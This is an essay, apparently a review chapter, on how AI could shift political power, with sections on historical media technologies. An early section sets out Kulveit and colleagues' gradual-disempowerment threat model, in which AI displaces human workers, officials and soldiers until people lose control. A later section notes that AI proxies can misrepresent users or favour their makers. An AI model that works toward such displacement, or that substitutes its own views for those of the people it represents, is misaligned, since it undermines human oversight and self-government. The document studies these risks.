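Nobody needs to plan a coup for people to lose control, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Their starting point is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well, and that this is partly because they cannot function without them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of its income goes to pay for labour. A café serves coffee to people who have money because somebody else needed their work. The process that worries Kulveit and colleagues goes roughly like this:

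1. Companies hand work and decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy. People have relatively less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers, and lose less by neglecting education or ignoring voters.
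4. AI takes over much of the work of officials, police and soldiers, which makes refusal and protest less effective.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which speeds up everything before it.
6. People can no longer change course, even if elections continue.

Culture changes at the same time, as people get more of their news, advice and even friendship from AI and so have less influence on one another's opinions. That is a political loss if Eubanks is right that citizens form their preferences by arguing among themselves.

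In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say in what the economy produces or the state does. In the absolute version, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more. In both versions most people lose power, but it might not pass to a small group of humans, because the owners and ministers nominally in charge might be unable to change much either.

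This conflicts with the market argument. Rivalry between companies is the best protection against a monopoly, but it also drives the first step on the list, since a company with no competitors could keep people in charge without losing business to a rival. Rivalry between states has the same effect, because a government that insists on human officials and officers may fear falling behind one that does not.

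### Whether institutions serve only those they need

The argument depends on the claim that states and markets look after people largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues support this claim with the example of rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and remains one of the most democratic countries, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people for most other work.

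Pensioners are harder for the theory to explain. They do little paid work and few of them could fight, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. A defender of the theory could answer that votes have force only because officials count them and soldiers accept the result, so votes may not protect people from rulers who no longer need that help. Even so, the example suggests that a group can keep its influence long after the economy stops needing its labour, if the institutions around it remain intact.

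Human ownership of AI is another possible safeguard. If AI earns the money and people own the AI, they can spend dividends as they now spend wages. This would require much wider ownership than exists today, or a government that taxes AI profits and shares them out. Kulveit and colleagues accept that either could keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would keep them in control, because AI-run businesses may become too fast and complicated for their owners to supervise. Redistribution also makes citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state relies less on them. Most people with a pension fund already don't know what its companies are doing. They still get paid, but they rely on courts and regulators to make sure of it, so ownership protects people only as long as the government enforces it.

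The most important reply is therefore that people can still vote. Voters can tax AI, restrict it or throw out a government that gives too much away, and the Democrats who won Senate seats in 2026 after campaigning against giveaways to technology billionaires show that candidates can win on the issue. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue but matter less as politicians come to rely on AI to tell them what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law says. Kingsland's ordinance, which ChatGPT mostly wrote, is a small step in that direction, though the councillors could still have read the text more carefully or voted no.

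### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this story are strangely passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss leads to another but hardly any ways a loss provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, tried to spoil its training data and bargained over it through their unions. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier victims of automation did. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI, and thinks the result will vary by place.

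Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies will use their wealth to influence both the state and public opinion, and that governments with advanced AI may be able to predict unrest and shut it down early. Jedlička is right that this is an assumption and that resistance deserves more attention. But resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

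Not all differences between countries count against concentration. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections could soften the shock, and that the Chinese Communist Party's grip on the economy could let it control how AI spreads. Party control might well keep humans in charge of AI, but power would rest with a few people who would be very hard to remove.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The timing of any resistance also matters, because a strike would put no pressure on anyone if nobody needed the strikers' work. The Writers Guild won its protections in 2023 because the studios could not make films and television without writers.

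## The view that AI can make representation more inclusive

Governments make most decisions after hearing from very few of the people affected. A nurse on night shifts can't get to the council meeting, and someone who reads English slowly will struggle to read a draft bill. Optimists think AI can make it much easier for citizens to take part and for officials to read what citizens send them. Lobbyists and donors already have the government's attention, so the people it has seldom heard from should gain the most.

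The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma in public consultation. A consultation ought to include as many people as possible, give each of them an equal say and get them to think carefully, but organisers usually have to give up one of the three. A referendum gives millions of people one vote each, though many will have thought about the question for only a few minutes. In a citizens' assembly, residents picked by lot spend days on a question as equals, but Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that an assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members.

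Getting all three takes a long time. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how American patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to work out a new formula for allocating donated kidneys through debate. Doctors and patient groups both praised the result.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement if they reason together freely and as equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In the main version, about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other, and a round took about 15 minutes:

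1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons.
2. A language model read the paragraphs and drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model, trained on how earlier participants had ranked such statements, predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the best drafts, which the members then ranked themselves.
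5. Each person criticised the winning statement. The system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticisms and went through the same selection again.
6. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in the fourth step, the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. Suppose two people rank the drafts A, B, C, two others rank them C, B, A, and a fifth puts B first. B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because three of the five people prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. When no draft beats all the others, the rule compares the strength of chains of these pairwise wins. Under this rule, near-identical drafts don't split the vote. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed.

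The researchers also tested the machine against people. In 75 groups of six, one member picked at random received some training and wrote statements for the other five, with a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view. Professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs. But the machine took seconds rather than several minutes, which matters to a city that wants to run five hundred groups at once.

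Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues scored each group by the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 and an evenly split one scores 0. Scores rose by about eight points on average. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change. However, opinions seemed to converge just as much when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or AI. In that case, AI would help by providing a mediator to groups that could not afford a human one.

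The finding most relevant to inclusion is that the views of outnumbered members gained weight in the machine's statements after the round of criticism. According to an analysis of the wording, their views had 29% of the weight in the first statements, equal to their average share of a group, and 36% in the revised ones. Members still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

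Most participants came from a website that recruits people for online studies, but the researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. But nobody gave evidence to this assembly, as experts would in a real one, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group believe the same wrong figure about immigration, the statement may well include it.

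Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around reaching consensus, and that a machine searching for the most agreeable wording may get in the way of people working out what they think. A statement in favour of "fair rents", for example, might satisfy both tenants and landlords without settling anything. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it does so fairly. That seems right for a group that wants to understand where it stands, but it helps less when a council has to set a rent cap.

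When AI mediates between participants privately, they lose the chance to talk with one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, and the Habermas Machine's designers accept that private mediation may do little to build trust. But people who would keep quiet among confident speakers may write down what they really think.

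AI can instead be used to run the conversation. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, in which people met by video in groups of eight to ten. Software managed the queue to speak, nudged those who had not spoken and stepped in when someone was rude. Human experts answered the groups' questions. The process took about ten hours, so it was much more demanding for participants than the Habermas Machine, but they did talk to one another.

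### From five people to a thousand

According to Enríquez and colleagues, AI's main advantage is that each extra participant requires a little computing instead of a facilitator's time. But experiments with the Habermas Machine used at most five opinions at a time, and its designers warn that the same method might produce short, bland statements if they had to satisfy a thousand people.

Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results, making 111 statements in all. Any resident could check how their table's view fared at each level. The researchers say this still needs testing.

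One risk is that whoever draws up the seating plan has some influence over the result. Suppose 100 of the thousand residents use wheelchairs and object to a plan for the town square. If the organisers spread them evenly, each table has one objector. If the tables' statements then leave out those objections, nobody at the later stages will know that 100 people objected. If the organisers seat the 100 together, ten tables will report the problem.

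Ordinary AI summaries tend to underrepresent people with unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives, and asked each person whether they thought most of the country disagreed with them. Eighteen language models summarised the opinions. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of such summaries, scored how well each summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

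All the models did worse for people who thought they were in the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI, compared with only 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups. The scores are rough, since they correlate only moderately (about 0.48) with people's own judgements. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a related test with up to 300 opinions, the summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100.

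These results don't contradict the Habermas Machine's, because that system has two safeguards that a council lacks when it pastes a thousand comments into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The Habermas Machine predicts how each person would vote, and it lets dissenters object before it finishes. The dissenters' views gained weight after they objected.

Using AI to run public discussions may also change who takes part. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A government that used AI to consult citizens about AI policy could therefore hear from too few sceptics.

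### Engaged California

Governments have used software to find common ground for about a decade. In 2015, Taiwan's government used a website called Pol.is to consult people about how to regulate Uber. Pol.is users post short statements and vote on one another's, and a program groups the users by how they voted. Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's first digital minister, later advised California on a similar programme.

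Engaged California started in early 2025. The state had planned to ask about social media rules for young people, but a democracy.community column reports that officials changed the subject after the Los Angeles fires, weeks before the launch. The change was reasonable, but officials made it without involving the public.

From mid-March to 16 May, people who had lived through the fires commented on ten topics, including housing, emotional well-being and fire prevention. Experts in policy and disaster relief then used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, which participants discussed and voted on. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, burying power lines and making electrical equipment safer had the most support, at 92%, followed by better water supplies for firefighters, at 87%.

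By July, nearly 8,000 people had signed up, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The 19 options received 3,977 votes in total, or about 209 each, so only a small fraction of those who signed up can have voted on a typical option. Participants also opted in, according to the Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, and they were not paid. Someone living in a motel and working two jobs was probably less likely to take part than a retired homeowner.

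Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, considers the pilot a reasonable success given how quickly the state had to organise it. He praises its civility, which is notable for an online discussion of a disaster. But he writes that the participants were not fully representative and that a brief exchange of text cannot settle complicated trade-offs. For example, almost everyone near a fire zone would like power lines buried, but the action plan showed people that option without a price. Weinberg is a sympathetic critic, as a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, which was a partner in the project.

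It is hard to tell whether the consultation changed policy. Engaged California lists what governments have done about each priority, but some of those actions came before participants had settled on the priorities. In March 2025, when people had barely begun to comment and no one had voted on the idea, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up the burying of power lines. Other measures, such as centres that help people with building permits, are ones a government might take after any large fire. The state told participants that reaching a consensus would let them "inform" what officials did, which is less than a promise to act on it. Weinberg would like future participants to have a formal role, such as making recommendations that serve as the basis for legislation.

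A second round asked state employees how to make government work better. GovTech reports that more than 1,400 of them contributed 2,627 ideas, including one to let people sign forms digitally so that staff no longer had to "flatten" them through a complicated procedure. Self-selection matters much less here, because an agency can learn that a form is broken from just one person.

In May 2026, the state opened the platform to all Californians and invited them to submit ideas about AI. A smaller group was then supposed to discuss policy in live forums. Lisbeth Perez of the news site MeriTalk reports that the state planned to choose the group's members to reflect the workforce. That is a sensible way to address self-selection, though it leaves out pensioners. The state published its report on 13 October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*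 (2026), people most wanted to hold AI companies responsible for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

By then it was too late to influence that year's laws. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Newsom had until 30 September to act on bills from his final scheduled legislative session. He signed several that day, including bills limiting the use of AI in patient care and in firing workers. He may have seen early results from the consultation, but any law that follows from the finished report will mostly be up to his successor.

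### Team Mirai

Consultations leave decisions to the people already in office. Cheaper campaigns could change who gets elected, as people also hoped social media would. Takahiro Anno, the engineer whose AI avatar answered voters' questions in Tokyo, founded a party called Team Mirai ("future") in 2025. It keeps its manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers edit code together, and lets people talk to a chatbot that turns their suggestions into proposed changes. The party decides which changes to accept. It has also built software that explains bills before parliament in plain language.

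Anno won the party's first seat in July 2025, in the upper house. In the lower house election of February 2026, the party won 11 of 465 seats, with a little under 7% of the proportional vote. This is much stronger evidence than a candidate only getting onto the ballot, because members of a new party now vote in a national parliament.

All 11 seats came from party lists, which give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes. George Hubac won a larger share, nearly 10%, in his Florida primary but lost because only one candidate could win. AI may make it cheaper to reach 7% of voters anywhere, but in many countries 7% of the vote wins few or no seats.

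Nobody knows how many of Team Mirai's votes came from its use of AI. Anno was already well known, and the party stood out from its rivals by not promising to cut the consumption tax. Software engineers run the party and can build tools that most new parties would have to buy. Other parties could more easily copy its method of writing a manifesto than its tools, though a party that chooses which of the public's suggestions to adopt keeps most of the control over the manifesto.

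### Letters to legislators

Sanders's project, the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE), uses AI to explain Massachusetts bills. It also explains the legislative process and lets people publish their testimony on bills. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders presents MAPLE as a way to empower groups, but does not report how many people used it or whether any bill changed as a result.

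Writing the letter is a separate obstacle. In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The reply rate was only about two percentage points lower for the AI's emails than for those written by people.

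AI can help constituents who find writing difficult get a response from their legislators. In an experiment by Kreps and Kriner, legislators replied to letters written by GPT-3 nearly as often as to letters by fluent human writers, and today's models write far better than GPT-3 did. But Kreps and Kriner ran the experiment because they were worried about fraud, and the same technology can help someone send letters from a thousand invented constituents. A reply also doesn't show that a letter had any influence, since a legislator's office can answer politely without anyone changing their mind.

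The experiment took place before most legislators had heard of chatbots. A representative who now assumes that letters take no effort to write may pay less attention to all of them, including those that people spent an evening writing. AI would then have made writing to a legislator easier but less useful. Phone calls and visits would count for more, which would favour people with time to spare.

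### AI that votes for you

A more radical proposal would have AI take part in politics so that people don't have to. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) imagine an AI that learns a citizen's political views. At first it might recommend how to vote on a ballot measure, asking the person questions when it needs to know more. Much more speculatively, it could cast the vote. In their most ambitious version, millions of these proxies would form a legislature and debate laws with one another.

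AI proxies are appealing because voters now give governments very little information. A ballot measure offers a yes or no vote on a fixed text, so a popular idea can fail because of one badly worded clause, and its supporters may have to wait years to try again. A proxy could compare twenty versions of the clause and tell the government which ones the voter would accept. Poorer people vote less often, so equal access to proxies could also give them more of a say. Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations, though someone would have to decide what is in those groups' interests.

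They acknowledge that a proxy could misunderstand its owner, favour the views of the company that made it, or be hacked. They suggest that it guess how its owner would answer, check with them, and learn from its mistakes how often it needs to ask. They worry most that people could lose the habit of governing themselves. They write that political preferences "don't magically appear in our heads" but come from education, discussion and debate, as Eubanks also argues. A person who lets a proxy argue for them may therefore end up with no opinions of their own for it to represent.

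The proxies' mistakes might also all favor the same side. If a million people's proxies made unrelated errors, most would cancel out. But if they all ran on one company's model, and it wrongly switched 20,000 votes (2%) from no to yes, the margin would change by four percentage points. Whoever could adjust that model would hold a good deal of political power.

There is now some evidence from a working system. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a public website, described in *Habermolt*, where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals, it joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion, and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. Users can correct anything it has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to have misrepresented them. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents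 and had held 140 deliberations.

The opinions that agents wrote alone were very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes about the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions were just as similar when they came from agents that people ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed one may have been unusual. Low and colleagues also point out that similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. Still, the agents often seem to have given the model's view of the subject rather than the user's.

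Asking the user seems to help, but it takes up the user's time, which is the problem proxies were meant to solve. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models well away from formal decisions. They want AI to make information easier to find and leave the thinking to people, because thinking is what changes minds. This is safer, but it helps the nurse on night shifts less. A fair compromise would be a proxy that reads the ballot, asks her five good questions and leaves the vote to her.

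### A citizens' assembly on AI

Some people want the public to decide how fast AI should develop. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) argue for a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation between the United States and China to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and leaves only if he expects someone else to. Landemore and Tang argue that the two countries would likewise each do better if both slowed down, but each fears being the only one to do so.

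Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down together is worth 3 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2 from racing, so it should slow down if *p* is more than 2/3. It doesn't have to be forced if it has enough confidence in its rival, which Landemore and Tang say requires a way to check what the other side is doing and a witness that everyone believes. They don't think this can come from evaluators whom the companies engage and who use the companies' own risk thresholds.

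The argument depends on those payoffs. If racing while the other country slows down were worth 4, each country would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, and no witness could change that. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well see the payoffs that way, because they think the first country to build much more capable AI will gain a lasting advantage. An assembly could try to persuade them that they are wrong, but it could not make them stop.

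Very little of this proposal needs AI. An assembly gets its authority from how it chooses its members and from its independence, and people have run assemblies without language models for decades. AI could make a worldwide assembly cheaper by translating between members who share no language and summarising submissions from thousands of other people, but interpreters and clerks could also do this work.

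Polls may already show roughly what Americans want, without an assembly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites polls in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. An assembly could produce more considered and specific answers. But the government already has the polls, and Austin complains that a few executives and officials are still making the decisions in private.

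## How earlier technologies changed political influence

Politicians, officials and voters have had chatbots for only about four years, too short a time to learn how AI will change a political system. Printing, radio, television, voting machines and the internet are older, and economists have measured some of their effects on votes, laws and public spending.

These effects are hard to measure because new technologies don't spread at random. American counties with many radios in 1930 tended to be richer than counties with few. If they later got more help from the government, the reason might have been their wealth or connections rather than their radios. Since no one assigned radios by lottery, researchers look for natural experiments, in which chance gives some places more of a technology than similar places. For instance, a hill may block the radio signal to one village but not the next,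 or a war may delay television in one city by several years.

### Radio and relief money

Between 1933 and 1935, an American emergency relief programme handed out $3.6 billion, when federal, state and local governments together spent about $12 billion a year. At its peak, it reached more than 20 million people. The federal government granted the money to the states, and each governor divided it among the state's counties.

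*Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) starts from the idea that a promise wins votes only if voters hear about it. Suppose two counties have 10,000 adults each. Half of them vote, and a promise of relief money would win over one in ten of the voters who hear it. If 80% of people in the first county hear the promise, it wins 10,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 400 votes. If only 40% hear it in the second county, the same promise wins 200. A governor who wants to be re-elected will therefore send more money to the first county, until an extra dollar there wins no more votes than it would in the second.

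Radio changed who heard such promises. Newspapers were expensive to deliver to remote farms and no use to people who couldn't read. Comparing about 3,000 counties, Strömberg found that each additional percentage point of households with a radio brought a county 0.62% more relief money, after allowing for income, unemployment, education, race and other differences. A county where 50% of households had a radio would get about 12% more than an otherwise similar county where 30% did. Most of this effect came from voters hearing promises and knowing which politician to credit for keeping them. The rest came from higher turnout among people with radios. Counties received about 2% less for each additional percentage point of illiteracy.

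These figures come from a draft, but Strömberg reported the same pattern in the published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004). The result depends on accounting for every other important difference between the counties, which is hard to guarantee.

Radio seems to have made the government pay more attention to farmers and less educated people. But governors were dividing a limited sum, so counties with many new listeners gained partly at the expense of counties where few people could afford a radio. Something similar could happen if officials came to rely on comments sent through an AI tool. People who had never written to officials before might gain, while people who refused to use the tool would lose some of the attention they used to get.

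### Television and turnout

Television reached almost everyone within a generation. By 1960, 87% of American households had a set and watched it for an average of five and a half hours a day. One observer that year expected an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Voting then fell sharply, and Gentzkow (2006) concluded in *Television and Voter Turnout* that television had caused a good part of the decline.

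Television reached the first American cities more than ten years before the last, partly by accident. The government stopped new stations from being built during the Second World War to save materials. It then froze new licences from 1948 to 1952 because signals from neighbouring cities were interfering with each other. Big, wealthy cities tended to get stations first, but their broadcasts also reached small rural counties nearby. Gentzkow could therefore compare those counties with similar ones that did not yet have television.

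Television reduced turnout in US midterm elections by about 2% for every decade after it arrived, which accounts for half of the total decline in midterm turnout since the 1950s. The effect in presidential years was smaller and may have been zero.

Voter turnout fell as television spread, probably because viewers read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which covered politics more fully, especially congressional races. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates for Congress. Turnout also fell more where a station's broadcast area included many congressional districts, because the station could not cover any one race in much depth.

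Gentzkow did not measure who gained influence. The people who still voted presumably gained more say over local offices. Sitting politicians may have gained too. The political scientist Markus Prior, whom Gentzkow cites, argued that television increased their advantage over challengers.

Radio had the opposite effect on turnout, and Gentzkow suggests that this is partly because people can listen to it while they read a newspaper. The effect of chatbots may also depend on whether people use them alongside newspapers or instead of them. A chatbot that explains a ballot measure to a voter who would otherwise have guessed leaves that voter better informed. But if people ask a chatbot about local politics instead of reading the local paper, and the paper then closes, the chatbot will have much less local information to draw on.

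### Brazil's voting machines

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians who wanted to vote for a state legislator had to write the candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. In 1998, São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. According to the 1991 census, 23% of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note. Many voters handed in ballots that were blank or that officials couldn't count.

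Brazil's electoral court introduced voting machines to make counting faster and cheaper. A voter typed the candidate's number on a telephone-style keypad, and the machine showed the candidate's name, party and photograph. The voter could then confirm the choice or start again. If no candidate had that number, the machine displayed a warning before the vote was final.

In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got electronic voting machines, because there weren't enough for everyone. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) compared municipalities just above and below this cutoff, which were otherwise similar. The machines reduced blank and invalid votes, adding more than ten valid votes for the state legislature per 100 people who turned out. Turnout didn't change. The effect was larger where more people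 were illiterate, and left-wing parties increased their share of the vote.

Fujiwara tested whether this changed what governments did by comparing states with different shares of voters in municipalities above the line. Those municipalities switched to machines in 1998, and the rest switched in 2002. In a state with 70% of its voters above the line, 70% switched in 1998 and 30% in 2002. In a state with 30% above the line, the shares were reversed. If the machines affected policy, it should have changed faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002. Health spending followed that pattern, but general economic conditions did not.

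Richer Brazilians often pay for private doctors, so public health care matters most to the poor. Fujiwara estimates that electronic voting machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by 34% over eight years. The proportion of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by seven percentage points, and the proportion whose babies had a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. Better educated mothers saw no such improvement, which suggests that the cause was not a general advance in medicine.

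This voting machine is the clearest case of more inclusive representation, as defined here, among the technologies that economists have studied. Governments counted the votes of people they had in effect been ignoring, and then did more of what those people needed. This result was largely unplanned, and the machine's head designer described the fall in wasted votes as a surprise.

*Free or fair elections?* (2020) is more cautious about the machines. It accepts that they made voting easier for less educated people and prevented officials from altering the totals during the count. But municipalities with machines then had larger increases in registered voters, a sign that some people may have started voting more than once. The paper also finds that giving poorer people more effective votes doesn't necessarily increase public spending. That doesn't directly contradict Fujiwara, because a state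 can spend a larger share of its budget on health without spending more in total. But it does suggest that making voting easier helps less if the election is unfair in some other way.

### Who chooses what people hear

In Germany, the government used radio against the Nazis for more than three years, and then the Nazis took over the same transmitters. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) explains that stations at first broadcast mostly concerts, plays and lectures. In 1929, German nationalists, including the Nazis, organised a referendum against the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by adding political news that favoured its own side. During the election campaigns that followed, most large parties could speak on the radio, but the Nazis and the Communists could not. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took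 control of the stations, which broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the March election.

Adena and colleagues estimated radio signal strength in every locality from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They then compared how places with good and bad reception voted.

| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
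|---|---|---:|---:|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazi government | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Adena and colleagues found no effect of radio in the 1928 election, when programmes were not yet political. This makes it unlikely that places with good reception had different politics to begin with.

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed that the party could not have taken power without radio, while some historians think propaganda added little. Estimates fall between these views, with radio accounting for roughly a quarter of the Nazis' gains in the 1933 election since the previous one, four months earlier. Over those months, the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings.

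Even complete control of the radio didn't let the Nazis persuade everyone. In places with a long history of antisemitism, their broadcasts led to more deportations of Jews, often after neighbours denounced them, and to more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In places with little such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect, probably because people who disliked the message came to think worse of the government behind it.

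Hitler inherited state control of political radio news from the Weimar Republic. In the 1920s, the republic worried that uncontrolled radio would give somebody too much influence over the masses, so it took a majority stake in the agency that produced political news and, according to Adena and colleagues, required its editors to follow the official line. Public AI modeled on postal services or public broadcasters could likewise pass to a later government that abuses it.

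German radio also suggests that using a technology doesn't necessarily bring political power. Millions of Germans listened to the radio both before and after January 1933, but the people who chose the programmes gained power. A chatbot user has more control than a radio listener because they choose the question, but the company still decides how to train the model to answer.

A private owner can influence votes too, though perhaps not by as much. The cable channel Fox News started in 1996 and had reached only some American towns by 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, found that Republicans gained between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points in towns that got the channel. They estimated that it persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. A gain of half a point rarely matters, but it could have in 2000, when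 George W. Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, by 537 votes.

Governments that could not choose what people saw on the internet could sometimes still block some of it. Between 2008 and 2017, third-generation (3G) mobile networks let people browse the web and watch videos on their phones for the first time. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of these networks with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries. It compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. It also used lightning as a check, because frequent strikes damage equipment and so delay new networks for reasons unrelated to politics.

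In an average region, 39% of people gained access to 3G over a decade, and this reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* compares this to the effect of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment. Confidence fell only in countries that did not censor the internet. People in censored countries also went online more once they had 3G, so the fall depended on the information they could find there rather than on access alone.

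Much of that information was about real corruption. After a scandal, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government corrupt than people in regions without it. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government. Confidence in the local police did not change anywhere, presumably because people could already see what the police were like.

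### Competition among printers

Johannes Gutenberg's press was operating by the 1450s. Book prices then fell by about 2.4% a year for over a century, according to a research summary by Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold for the LSE. At that rate, a book that cost 100 coins would cost about 9 a hundred years later. The effect on politics varied more, depending on how many printers a city had.

Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, studied over 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe. They used statistical methods to score the language of religious works on a scale from Catholic to Protestant. Cities that had one more printing firm just before Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517 went on to print about 20% more Protestant material.

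Openness to new ideas could have attracted both printers and Protestants to these cities. To rule this out, Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, used the deaths of printers, whose timing had nothing to do with how open-minded a city was. Printers in a city often agreed not to compete, and a death could break up the agreement and let new firms in. Cities where a death had increased competition also printed more Protestant works.

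Competition among printers mattered partly because it left some of them dependent on customers other than the city council. A city with a single printer usually gave that firm its official work. If there were several, one was the official printer and the others had to find customers elsewhere. The official printers were not early supporters of the Reformation, probably because they didn't want to lose the council's business. Their competitors had less to lose by printing Luther, whose works sold well.

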